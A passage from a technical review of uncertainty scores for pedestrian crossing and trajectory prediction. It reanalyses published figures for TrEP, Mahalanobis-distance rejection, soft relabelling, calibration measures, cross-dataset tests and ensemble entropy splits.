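|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The loss is much higher for balanced evidence than for no evidence. If pedestrians of a certain kind cross exactly half the time, their average loss is lowest when the network outputs only about 0.12 units of evidence for each class, which gives a $u$ of 0.89. More training examples of the same kind would not change this. The "balanced and certain" case in the earlier table should therefore be rare in practice, and a high $u$ can mean either an unfamiliar pedestrian or a familiar but ambiguous one.

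If pedestrians of another kind cross nine times in ten, the loss is lowest with a little over four units of evidence for "crossing" and zero for "not crossing", even though one in ten does not cross. The predicted probability of crossing is then 0.84, lower than the true 0.90, and $u$ is 0.31.

Zhang and colleagues' printed formula differs in that it applies the penalty to all the evidence, including evidence for the correct class, and sets $\lambda$ to 10. If TrEP were trained with this formula, it could never be confident. Even for a pedestrian whose crossing was perfectly predictable, the loss would be lowest at 0.06 units of evidence, with a probability of 0.51 and a $u$ of 0.97. Their published predictions include a $u$ of 0.1, so the trained model probably used the penalty as Sensoy and colleagues defined it. The value of 10 may be the number of passes over which the weight rises.

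### Rejecting predictions above 0.6

For PIE and JAAD, Zhang and colleagues used clips that ended at least a second before the crossing. About a quarter of the PIE training clips and a fifth of the JAAD ones show people who cross. The PSI task is easier in one respect, because the model estimates the pedestrian's present intention more than it forecasts. It receives 15 frames and predicts the intention that human drivers assigned to the pedestrian in the sixteenth. About 63% of the PSI training clips are labeled "crossing".

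Evidential training by itself made little difference to accuracy, which went from 0.91 to 0.92 on PIE, from 0.87 to 0.88 on JAAD and from 0.83 to 0.82 on PSI. These changes could easily be due to chance. When Li and colleagues trained their own crossing model five times, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.005 on PIE and 0.013 on JAAD.

Zhang and colleagues then withheld every prediction with $u$ above 0.6. They do not explain how they chose that value. The first three columns below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

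| Data set | Coverage | Accuracy on all predictions | Accuracy on kept predictions | Accuracy on withheld predictions | Accuracy on kept predictions with an ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 96% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| JAAD | 89% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| PSI | 75% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

On PSI, 75% of predictions were kept, and 85% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was 82%, so about 73% of the withheld predictions were also correct ((0.82 − 0.75 × 0.85) / 0.25 = 0.73). The published figures are rounded to two decimals, so the true value could be anywhere from 69% to 77%. On JAAD, the range is 53% to 73%. On PIE, so few predictions were withheld that rounding allows anything from under 40% to over 90%.

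The score identified errors better than chance. On PSI, about 27% of the withheld predictions were wrong, compared with 15% of the kept ones. Withholding a quarter of the predictions removed a little over a third of the errors. An ideal score would have removed all of them, because only 18% of all predictions were wrong.

Accuracy also does not show which errors remain. On JAAD, *Temporal-contextual Event Learning for Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) lists TrEP with an accuracy of 0.88 and a recall of 0.54, so TrEP missed nearly half of the people who crossed. The precision and F1 that Zhang and colleagues report after rejection imply a recall of about 0.67 among the kept predictions. Rejection helped, but TrEP still predicted "not crossing" for about a third of the crossers whose predictions were kept. On PIE, the same calculation gives a recall of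 0.82 before rejection and 0.85 after.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the test clips by uncertainty $u$. Most performance measures fell as $u$ rose on all three data sets. The main exception was PIE, where F1 and AUROC were low among the most certain predictions even though accuracy was very high. They attribute this to the imbalance between crossers and non-crossers in those groups.

The TrEP paper does not test whether the ordinary version of TrEP, with a threshold on its probability, would have done as well at the same coverage. That comparison matters because $u$ and the probability are almost the same score.

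### How uncertainty and probability are linked

Subjective logic divides a total of 1 between the belief in each class, $b_k = e_k/S$, and the uncertainty $u$. To obtain probabilities, it then shares $u$ out among the classes. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019), which applies the same framework to sensor data, gives this step as $p_k = b_k + u/K$ when the shares are equal. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is therefore

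$$p = 1 - \frac{u}{2} - b_{\text{other}}$$

If the other class has no evidence, the last term is zero and $p = 1 - u/2$, so $p$ and $u$ can each be computed from the other.

Zhang and colleagues published $u$ and $p$ for six pedestrians from the PIE test set. They do not comment on the relation, but all six cases fit it to within rounding.

| Pedestrian | $u$ | $p$ | $1-u/2$ | Total evidence | Prediction | Rule at 0.6 |
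|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in front of the car to board a bus | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.760 | 2.2 | wrong | keeps |
| Another person boarding the same bus | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.805 | 3.1 | wrong | keeps |
| Typical non-crosser | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 18 | right | keeps |
| Person whose box moves sideways as the car turns | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.925 | 11 | right | keeps |
| Child crossing with an adult | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | undecided | withholds |
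| The adult with the child | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.665 | 1 | right | withholds |

Zhang and colleagues examined only six cases, chosen because they were interesting. The loss calculation above still gives a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, since training pushes the losing class's evidence to zero. Some evidential models replace ReLU with softplus, as *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) does. Softplus never outputs exactly zero, so the relation would hold only approximately for those models.

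Where the relation holds, keeping predictions with $u$ of at most 0.6 is the same as keeping those with a probability of at least 0.7. Where it fails, the uncertainty rule is more lenient. Belief in the other class can only lower $p$, so any prediction with a probability of at least 0.7 still has a $u$ of at most 0.6 and passes both rules. The only other predictions the uncertainty rule keeps are those with a lot of conflicting evidence. For example, it would keep a prediction with nine units of evidence for each class, although the predicted probability is 0.5.

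The threshold also requires little evidence, since a $u$ of 0.6 corresponds to only 1.33 units. Suppose that TrEP outputs two units for "not crossing" and none for "crossing". Then $S$ is 4, $u$ is 0.5 and the predicted probability of crossing is 25%, yet the rule passes "not crossing" on to the planner. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the cost rule would accept "not crossing" only if the probability of crossing were below 1%, which would need more than 98 units of evidence.

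The two people boarding the bus show another weakness. The model predicted "crossing" and the PIE label was "not crossing", but Zhang and colleagues concede that the prediction was reasonable in a sense because both people did walk in front of the car. They also report that the training set had no similar cases, so $u$ should have been high for both people if it measured unfamiliarity well, but it was 0.48 and 0.39. Withholding both predictions would require a threshold below 0.39.

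NC State University describes TrEP on a laboratory web page as having "calibrated uncertainty". Predictions are calibrated if, for example, those with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report no test of this, but their PSI results allow a rough one. Every withheld prediction had a $u$ above 0.6 and so a probability below 0.7. If those probabilities were accurate, fewer than 70% of the withheld predictions would have been right, but about 73% were. TrEP was probably too cautious about these pedestrians, as the loss calculation suggests.

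### Comparison with human disagreement

PIE and PSI record how individual viewers judged each pedestrian, so Zhang and colleagues could check whether TrEP was uncertain about the same pedestrians that viewers disagreed on. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all viewers agree, 0.81 when they split three to one, and 1 when they split evenly. TrEP was trained on a single label for each clip, not the individual votes.

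On both data sets, TrEP did worse on pedestrians whose intention viewers disagreed about. Its uncertainty also rose with disagreement on PSI (correlation 0.60), but on PIE the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction (−0.17). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels explain the difference. PSI has a label for every frame, so the model can learn how a pedestrian's apparent intention changes. PIE has one label for the whole time a pedestrian is in view, which may teach the model to ignore useful cues.

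Another difference, in what the model was trained to predict, may matter as much. On PSI, the viewers judged whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and the model predicted the same thing. On PIE, the viewers judged whether she wanted to cross, but Zhang and colleagues trained the model to predict whether she did. Viewers can easily agree that someone waiting at a red light wants to cross, while a model can find it hard to predict whether she will.

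The PSI result is also consistent with how the loss treats ambiguity. If viewers disagree about a certain kind of pedestrian, the labels for similar clips will probably conflict, which pushes the evidence towards zero. In that case the correlation shows that $u$ reflects aleatoric uncertainty, even though Sensoy and colleagues present it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Both correlations have p-values below 0.001, but the PSI result is probably less firm than its p-value implies because the clips are far from independent. Bokkasam and colleagues count only 180 pedestrians in PSI, and the training set alone has 6,262 clips, so each person appears in dozens of overlapping clips.

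The child in the table is the case described earlier. We can't tell from a $u$ of 1 whether the cause was too few children in the training data or the unfinished negotiation with the driver. TrEP has no image of the child, only a short box low in the picture. The adult beside the child was part of the same negotiation and received one unit of evidence. A fair test would compare many children with adults in similar situations.

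### Later work

The best-known successor is *AugTrEP* (Bhattacharjee and Waslander, 2024). It adds a second transformer, linked to the first, for the traffic scene, covering whether a crosswalk is visible and what the traffic light shows. On versions of the PIE test set that imitate partly hidden pedestrians, it had better accuracy, AUROC, F1 and precision than the baseline. Knowing what the traffic light shows can remove some uncertainty about a pedestrian whose box is incomplete. However, the headline results measure only the predictions, so they do not show whether AugTrEP's uncertainty is any better at finding errors.

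Tian and Ding worked on both TrEP and the PSI benchmark. In the supplement to PSI, Jing and colleagues describe a model that uses video and the drivers' written explanations to predict intention and trajectory, each with an uncertainty.

Testing TrEP on unfamiliar streets would be more demanding. Bokkasam and colleagues cite TrEP but did not include it among the eight crossing models they tested on Indian traffic. A direct check would be to repeat Vinkestijn and You's transfer of TrEP from PIE to JAAD with a threshold on $u$. If $u$ is useful, it should be higher for most JAAD pedestrians than on PIE.

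Some later models are more accurate than TrEP with rejection, even though they reject no predictions. With rejection, TrEP reached an accuracy of 0.93 on PIE at 96% coverage and 0.91 on JAAD at 89%. Li and colleagues list accuracies of 0.94 on PIE for Faster-PCPNet and 0.93 on JAAD for their own model, both at full coverage. These results are only roughly comparable, because the studies cut their clips differently and Li and colleagues used human-made labels as inputs. Liang and colleagues' model was slightly less accurate on JAAD than TrEP, at 0.87, but it identified 74% of the people who crossed, compared with TrEP's 54%.

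## Other ways to flag doubtful crossing predictions

TrEP's uncertainty is nearly the same score as its probability, but the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how much a pedestrian differs from the training data, adds separate information. Other researchers have changed the model's inputs or its training labels instead.

### Distance from the training data

Suppose a model describes each pedestrian by the height and width of the bounding box. People near the car have boxes that are both tall and wide, so the two measurements rise together. One pedestrian's box is two standard deviations taller and two wider than average, and another's is two taller and two narrower. Both are equally far from the average on each measurement, but the second combination is much rarer. If the correlation between height and width is 0.8, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.4 for the first pedestrian and 40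 for the second. The general formula is

$$D^2(\mathbf z) = (\mathbf z-\hat{\boldsymbol\mu})^\top\, \hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}^{-1}\, (\mathbf z-\hat{\boldsymbol\mu})$$

Here $\mathbf z$ is the list of numbers that describes the pedestrian and $\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}$ is its average over the training data. The covariance matrix $\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}$ shows how much each number varies and which ones vary together.

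Ashayer and colleagues compute the distance from their crossing model's internal values, after the model has combined its inputs. The inputs describe the pedestrian's attention, position and traffic situation, and include products of these. Some inputs come from explanations that drivers wrote when they labelled the PSI recordings. A car would not have these explanations, and a remark about someone stepping out could reveal the label. Accuracy on PSI 1.0 fell from 0.88 to 0.73 without the situation inputs, which include an encoding of text.

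They compared the distance with a score based on KL divergence. For each pedestrian, part of the network outputs a set of bell curves, and the score measures how far these lie from a standard bell curve. Training penalises the same quantity, which pushes the score towards zero for every pedestrian. In the six cases the paper describes, the score never exceeds 0.075, which may be why it separates wrong predictions from correct ones poorly.

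The next table gives averages over five training runs. Its last three rows are calculated from the published figures in the same way as for TrEP. PSI 2.0 extends PSI 1.0 from 110 videos to 204.

| Measure | PSI 1.0 | PSI 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for error detection, KL score | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| AUROC for error detection, Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy at 100% coverage | 0.888 | 0.708 |
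| Accuracy at 90% coverage | 0.914 | 0.731 |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | 0.935 | 0.752 |
| Accuracy on the withheld fifth | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Share of all errors in the withheld fifth | 54% | 32% |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage with an ideal score | 1.00 | 0.89 |

On PSI 2.0, only about half of the withheld predictions were correct, so a car would lose little by ignoring them. But a quarter of the kept predictions were also wrong, and these errors made up two thirds of the total.

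The abstract gives the gain at 80% coverage as "up to 0.4 percentage points", but the tables and main text show 4.7 points on PSI 1.0 and 4.4 on PSI 2.0, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. A more important discrepancy is that one table gives the accuracy on all PSI 2.0 predictions as 0.73 and another gives 0.708. This difference is about as large as the gain from withholding the first tenth of predictions.

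These results use a version of the distance that treats crossers and non-crossers as separate groups. With a single centre for all the training data, accuracy at 80% coverage was slightly lower, at 0.922 on PSI 1.0 and 0.745 on PSI 2.0. Ashayer and colleagues also tried the model's own confidence and entropy, and describe them as "competitive" but not as good as the distance. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much the distance improves on the probability that the model already outputs.

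### Which pedestrians got high scores

The largest distance in the paper, about 2,330, was for a pedestrian in a crowded PSI 2.0 scene with 12 vehicles and four pedestrians. The scene had no written explanations, so the model had only numerical inputs. Crowding alone doesn't explain the distance well, because another crowded scene had a distance of only 48. The missing text may account for much of the difference. If so, distances would be high for every pedestrian a real car encounters, since the car would have no written explanations either. Engineers would then have to retrain the model without text and reset the threshold.

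Parked cars hid one pedestrian's lower body, but the distance score was still low. It was 26.8, almost the same as the 26.5 for someone walking over a marked crosswalk in plain view. The model gave the half-hidden pedestrian a 0.23 probability of crossing. The distance depends only on the model's inputs, and the values for position and traffic can look ordinary when a person's legs are out of sight. A detector that also reported how much of the body was visible would give the rejection rule information that the distance lacks.

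The score made more sense 28 frames later in the same video, when a pedestrian had paused near parked cars. The distance was 119 and the probability was 0.40. Ashayer and colleagues chose these cases partly by their scores, so the cases do not show how often the distance misses a hidden pedestrian.

### Adding the traffic light

AugTrEP combines the traffic light with an estimate of uncertainty to predict crossing. Czech and co-authors also combined them in a 2023 conference paper, *Traffic light and uncertainty aware pedestrian crossing intention prediction for automated vehicles*, which the review *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) cites. Orvati Nia and Lin (2025), in *Traffic-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, used bounding boxes and the state of the light, and their accuracy on PIE was 4.75% above that of their baseline. This kind of gain removes errors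 without reducing coverage, but it is not available where there is no signal, as on many of the Indian streets that Bokkasam and colleagues filmed.

### Softer training labels

Labels can also make a model overconfident. *Uncertainty-Aware Pedestrian Crossing Prediction via Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Liu and Cheung, 2024) gives the example of a man who walks towards the road and turns away at the last moment. His label is 0, for "not crossing", although everything in the model's input suggests that he will cross. Dai and colleagues raised the accuracy of a crossing model called PCPA from 0.87 to 0.89 by removing the 10% of PIE training samples that it fitted worst.

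They then kept such samples but gave them soft labels, meaning values between 0 and 1. Their method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5. It works as follows:

1. Train a crossing model, then pick out the samples with an entropy above 0.9 and the wrong predictions with an entropy below 0.2.
2. Have a second network decide which of these samples to relabel and what value to give each one. Its inputs include the sample's entropy, its original label and its similarity to clear examples of crossers and non-crossers.
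3. Retrain the crossing model on the new labels.
4. Reward the second network by the change in accuracy plus F1 on separate validation recordings, and repeat.

Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. The second network runs only during training, so it does not slow the crossing model down in the car.

After relabelling, accuracy on PIE rose by one to four points for all four models tested, and the best went from 0.92 to 0.93. On the JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels, accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.66, with an F1 of 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.56. About 62% of the pedestrians in this part of JAAD cross. If the test portion has the same mix, a model that always predicted "crossing" would have an accuracy of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.77, so the JAAD results are still weak.

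The relabelled models were less certain when they were wrong. Of their wrong predictions, 82% had an entropy above 0.7, compared with 56% for the original models. Entropy is above 0.7 when the predicted probability is between about 0.19 and 0.81, so withholding all such predictions would catch most errors. Dai and colleagues do not report what share of predictions this rule would keep. Soft labels tend to make a model less certain about all pedestrians, so the rule would probably withhold more correct predictions too. However, the paper's plots show that the remaining confident predictions became more accurate for three models.

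For the man who turned away, the new label was 0.64, and the retrained model's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.64. Because the method had relabelled this sample, the example shows that the model learned the new label, not that it would be more cautious about a similar pedestrian it hadn't seen. The reward also treats both kinds of error alike, although raising the label of someone who nearly crossed makes a car more careful and lowering the label of someone who suddenly stepped out makes it less careful.

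### From one data set to another

A model's results on its own data set are a poor guide to how it will perform on other streets. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) trained eleven crossing models on each of three data sets and tested them on all three. The data sets were PIE, the 648 JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels, and all 2,580 JAAD pedestrians. The models ranged from networks that use a single image to ones that combine images, body pose and position. None of them received the car's speed, because only PIE records it.

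Every model did much worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guessing. No model was clearly the best. General video networks designed to recognise actions did about as well as models built for pedestrians.

Part of the difficulty is that the proportion of pedestrians who cross differs between data sets. It is 28% in PIE, 62% among the JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels and 19% in all of JAAD. A model that has learned how common crossing is in one data set will output probabilities that are too high or too low in another, even if it recognises each person's behaviour correctly.

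Gesnouin and colleagues also measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by the model's confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. For this test, they averaged the outputs of three versions of each model, each trained on a different data set. Two of the averaged models had almost the same AUROC on the full JAAD set, 0.70 and 0.71, but their ECEs were 0.03 and 0.22.

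They then tried several ways of improving calibration on a single video network. The table shows the average ECE over the three data sets.

| Method | Trained and tested on the same data set | Average of models from all three data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Dropout during testing | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| Last layer with a spread of weights | 0.070 | 0.042 |
| No adjustment | 0.074 | 0.077 |
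| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| No adjustment and no pre-training | 0.166 | 0.096 |

Temperature scaling went from best to second worst, perhaps because its constant came from recordings like the training data and other streets need a different one. Dropout during testing runs the network several times, switching off random parts each time, and averages the outputs. The most robust method replaced each fixed weight in the last layer with a range of possible values.

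The right-hand column is still a fairly easy test, because one of the three averaged models was always trained on the data set used for testing. The experiment also measures calibration rather than error detection. A model that output 0.62 for every JAAD pedestrian with behaviour labels would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its constant uncertainty could not distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones.

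More recent models have the same problem. When Vinkestijn and You trained a model called ViCross on PIE and tested it on JAAD, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.48 at every horizon from one to four seconds. Its accuracy at four seconds was still 0.70, because it predicted "crossing" for almost nobody and 66% of the cases were non-crossers. People with higher predicted probabilities of crossing were, on the whole, less likely to cross, so a rejection rule based on such a model's probability could not be trusted. Many studies still don't test models on a data set they weren't trained on. The main results for *TrajFusionNet+*, for example, come from training and testing on the same data set, although it also has results for PIE and JAAD combined.

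### Are the crossing probabilities accurate?

Ashayer and colleagues report an ECE of 0.05 on PSI 1.0 when they use the model's confidence in its chosen answer, but 0.36 when they use the probability of crossing for the same predictions. They attribute the larger figure partly to class imbalance, but it cannot be a true calibration error. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, can never be smaller than the square of the ECE. The square of 0.36 is 0.13, but their Brier score is 0.093.

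An ECE near 0.36 could arise if the software compared the probability of crossing with the share of correct predictions instead of the share of people who crossed. Suppose the model gives each pedestrian in a group a 0.1 probability of crossing, and one in ten crosses. The probability is exactly right, but the prediction "not crossing" is correct for 90% of them, so the mistaken comparison gives an error of 0.8.

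A low expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026), a study of detecting pedestrians by sound, found an ECE of about 0.07 for a model whose "pedestrian" predictions were right only 18% of the time. The model was overconfident when it predicted a pedestrian and underconfident when it predicted none, and the two errors cancelled out. A crossing model needs a separate check of its "not crossing" predictions, because confident errors there are more dangerous.

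Ashayer and colleagues' model was clearly overconfident on PSI 2.0. Its log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, was 0.753. This is worse than the 0.693 it would get by outputting 0.5 for every pedestrian, even though about seven in ten of its predictions were right. Temperature scaling reduced the log loss to 0.562.

Common training methods also distort probabilities. PIE has about 2.6 non-crossers for every crosser, and Gesnouin and colleagues gave crossers correspondingly more weight so that the network would not neglect them. If a certain kind of pedestrian crosses one time in ten, a network trained this way would tend to predict a probability of 0.22. That may help it catch crossers, but its probabilities would need correcting for the weighting before a cost rule could compare them with fixed limits.

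Many papers do not measure calibration. *MTF-Net* (2026) presents AUROC as its measure of "probabilistic confidence", but AUROC depends only on how the model ranks its predictions.

There is even less published evidence on the calibration of vision-language models. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, on validation clips from JAAD, PIE and a third data set. With the best prompt, its accuracy was 0.72 and the average logarithm of its probability for the correct answer was −1.52. Always giving each answer a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69 in natural logarithms, so GPT-4V's probabilities were much worse than its accuracy suggests. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured the probabilities, since a language model can divide its probability among several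 wordings of the same answer.

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Seeing Beyond Frames*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a one-word answer on whether JAAD pedestrians would cross, so the model gave no probability to check. Its accuracy was 0.73. When it answered "crossing", it was right 96% of the time, but it identified only 69% of the people who crossed. These figures imply that fewer than half of its "not crossing" answers were right. A car could use the "crossing" answers and withhold the rest, but it would then have no usable prediction that anyone will stay on the pavement.

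Asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree could provide an uncertainty score. Zambare and colleagues asked five times per clip, but with settings meant to make the answers identical. Asking repeatedly also takes time. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on video from pedestrians' own virtual-reality headsets, and general-purpose models took 0.12 to 1.35 seconds per answer. Five answers in a row would take 0.6 to 6.8 seconds, and the woman at the kerb is less than three seconds away.

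## Uncertainty scores for predicted trajectories

A predicted path is always off by some distance, unlike a crossing prediction, which is right or wrong. Researchers usually report this error as the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over the whole forecast, or the final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last moment. An engineer who wants to reject wrong paths must first decide how many metres of error count as wrong. In *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) counted a five-second vehicle forecast as accurate if its ADE was below 1.6 metres.

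### When a wide spread is right

Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second reaches a street corner where half of people go straight on and half turn 90 degrees. Three seconds later she will be 4.2 metres from the corner on one of the two paths, and the two possible positions are 5.9 metres apart. The best possible forecast gives each path a probability of 0.5. Its spread is wide, but a narrower one would be overconfident. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, with a vehicle at a T-junction.

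The error of this forecast depends on the measure. One of the two paths is exactly right, so the smallest error among the predicted paths, called minADE, is zero. The average error of the two paths at three seconds is 3.0 metres. Many benchmarks use minADE because it does not penalise a model for including a path that the person could have taken but didn't. A rule that rejects forecasts with widely spread paths would reject this one, although no model could do better.

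A network can learn how wide the spread should be from its own misses. Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026), in *DD-MDN*, describe the usual training loss for a single bell curve, which has one term for the miss and one for the width. If the spread $\sigma$ is the same in every direction and the prediction misses by a distance $e$, the loss is

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + 2\ln\sigma$$

A narrow spread makes the first term large when the prediction misses, and a wide spread makes the second term large. If every miss is one metre, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ is 0.71 metres.

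### The entropy of predicted positions

The simplest score for a trajectory measures how spread out the predicted positions are at each moment. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, take all the positions that a model predicts for one moment, fit a two-dimensional bell curve to them and compute its entropy:

$$H = 1 + \ln 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\boldsymbol\Sigma|$$

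The determinant $|\boldsymbol\Sigma|$ of the covariance matrix grows as the predicted positions spread over a larger area. The entropy is 1.45 when the standard deviation is 0.5 metres in every direction and 4.22 when it is 2 metres. Shao and colleagues use either the average entropy over all future time steps or the entropy at the last one.

A single bell curve poorly describes where the pedestrian at the corner might go. Suppose the model's uncertainty along each path is only 0.3 metres. The fitted curve also covers the gap between the paths, where nobody will walk, and its entropy is 2.73, the same as for a single path with a standard deviation of about 0.95 metres.

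Distelzweig and colleagues instead use a mixture of bell curves, one for each group of likely positions. A mixture has no simple entropy formula, so they estimate the entropy by drawing many sample positions and averaging the negative logarithm of the probability density at each. For the corner, the result is 1.12, of which 0.43 comes from uncertainty along a path and 0.69 from the choice between two paths. However, the score would be the same if the paths ended 60 metres apart, and that distance matters to a car that has to avoid both.

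### Disagreement between networks

Researchers compare several networks to find out whether a forecast depends on randomness in training. Shao and colleagues trained an ensemble of five, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the training data. Monte Carlo dropout, which applies dropout during testing as described earlier, is a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only one trained network.

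The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big]}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H[p_k]}_{\text{average entropy of the members}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of member $k$, and $K$ is the number of members. Researchers interpret the average entropy, which measures how uncertain the members are individually, as aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information, which measures how much they disagree, as epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to two networks that predict whether the pedestrian at the corner will turn or go straight. Entropy is in bits, so an even split scores 1.

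| Probability of "turn", network A | Probability of "turn", network B | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Two networks that both predict 50/50 produce the same average as two that are certain of opposite outcomes. Only mutual information distinguishes these cases, which is useful to engineers because more training data might resolve the disagreement but not the shared 50/50 prediction.

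But the difference matters less for rejecting errors, because in both cases a car that acted on "turn" would have no good reason to expect that prediction to be right. Mutual information is 0 for the even split, so a rule based on it would keep that prediction. Mutual information is also 0 in the last row, even if the pedestrian goes straight and both networks are wrong. Networks trained on the same recordings can easily make the same mistake.

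### Finding wrong manoeuvres

Shao and colleagues tested these scores on three predictors. They built one, GRIP+++, by adding a manoeuvre classifier to an existing network that represents road users as a graph. GRIP+++ first predicts whether a road user will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop, then forecasts a path for that manoeuvre. It uses three seconds of observed movement to predict the next three. They trained it on SinD, a set of 13,248 tracks that a drone recorded above a signalised intersection in China. The tracks include pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles, but the results don't separate them.

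The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong manoeuvre predictions.

| Uncertainty score | Five-member ensemble | Single networks | One evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.918 | 0.858–0.867 | 0.912 |
| Total entropy | 0.911 | – | 0.912 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.903 | 0.863–0.871 | 0.909 |
| Mutual information | 0.864 | – | 0.911 |

Of the ensemble's scores, the highest probability worked best and mutual information worst, as the 50/50 example would suggest. Disagreement between the ensemble's members made up only about a fifth of the average total entropy, so mutual information left out most of the uncertainty that the ensemble measured.

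Averaging the five networks helped more than the choice of score. It raised the AUROC of the highest probability by about 0.05, while total entropy and highest probability differed by less than 0.01. The five sets of errors are not identical, so the AUROCs are not strictly comparable, but the ensemble also did better on the cut-off curve drawn by Shao and colleagues, which is a risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk. Average accuracy along the curve was 0.984 to 0.989 for the ensemble and 0.979 to 0.982 for the single networks.

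The evidential network had an AUROC of about 0.91 with every score. Its separate uncertainty score, $u$, reached 0.910, which was no improvement over the probability, as in TrEP. Its average accuracy along the cut-off curve was 0.978, slightly below that of the single networks. Shao and colleagues suggest that the penalty in the evidential loss made its predictions less accurate. For detecting errors alone, one evidential network is still an alternative to five ordinary ones and needs less computation.

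### Finding inaccurate paths

For trajectories, the cut-off curve shows the average error, in metres, of the predictions that remain after rejection. Shao and colleagues summarise the curve with an improvement score, which is 0 if the rejection rule does no better than removing predictions at random and 1 if it removes them in order of their true error, largest first.

On SinD, the spread among the five members' paths scored 0.79, and the spread among the paths for different manoeuvres scored 0.68. The measures from the manoeuvre classifier, including mutual information, all scored about 0.47. Shao and colleagues conclude that disagreement between networks detects inaccurate paths better than the range of possible manoeuvres does. But they compared the members' paths only for the manoeuvre the road user actually made, which a car would not know in advance. This favours disagreement in the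 comparison, because it removes the main reason for a correct forecast to be spread out.

They ran the other two predictors, Trajectron++ and PGP, on nuScenes. PGP samples routes along a map of the lanes, then groups the resulting paths into a few clusters.

| Predictor | Error measure | Improvement score, one network | Improvement score, five-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Average error of all paths | 0.91 | 0.92 |
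| Trajectron++ | Error of the best path | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| PGP | Error of the best path | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| PGP | Final error of the best path | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The spread matched the average error better than it matched the error of the best path, as it would for the pedestrian at the corner. For PGP, using the spread to remove forecasts was not much better than removing them at random. Shao and colleagues think the random sampling and the clustering may be responsible, since both affect how far apart the paths lie. Clustering the paths of all five networks together gave scores of 0.26 and 0.33, no better than the plain ensemble.

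They conclude that uncertainty is promising for detecting failures, but that engineers should use it with caution and design the score for each predictor. The AUROC for wrong manoeuvres also fell to about 0.79 at an American intersection that was not in the training data.

### How closely uncertainty follows error

Distelzweig and colleagues applied the entropy split to the final positions of vehicles in nuScenes. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to each of three networks' forecasts and drew the same number of samples from each mixture. They estimated each network's entropy by scoring its samples under its own mixture, and the total entropy by scoring all the samples under the average of the three mixtures. Mutual information was the total entropy minus the average of the three networks' entropies.

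The next table shows how each part correlates with minADE, the error of the best of five paths. LAformer and LaPred, like PGP, are networks that use lane maps.

| Networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
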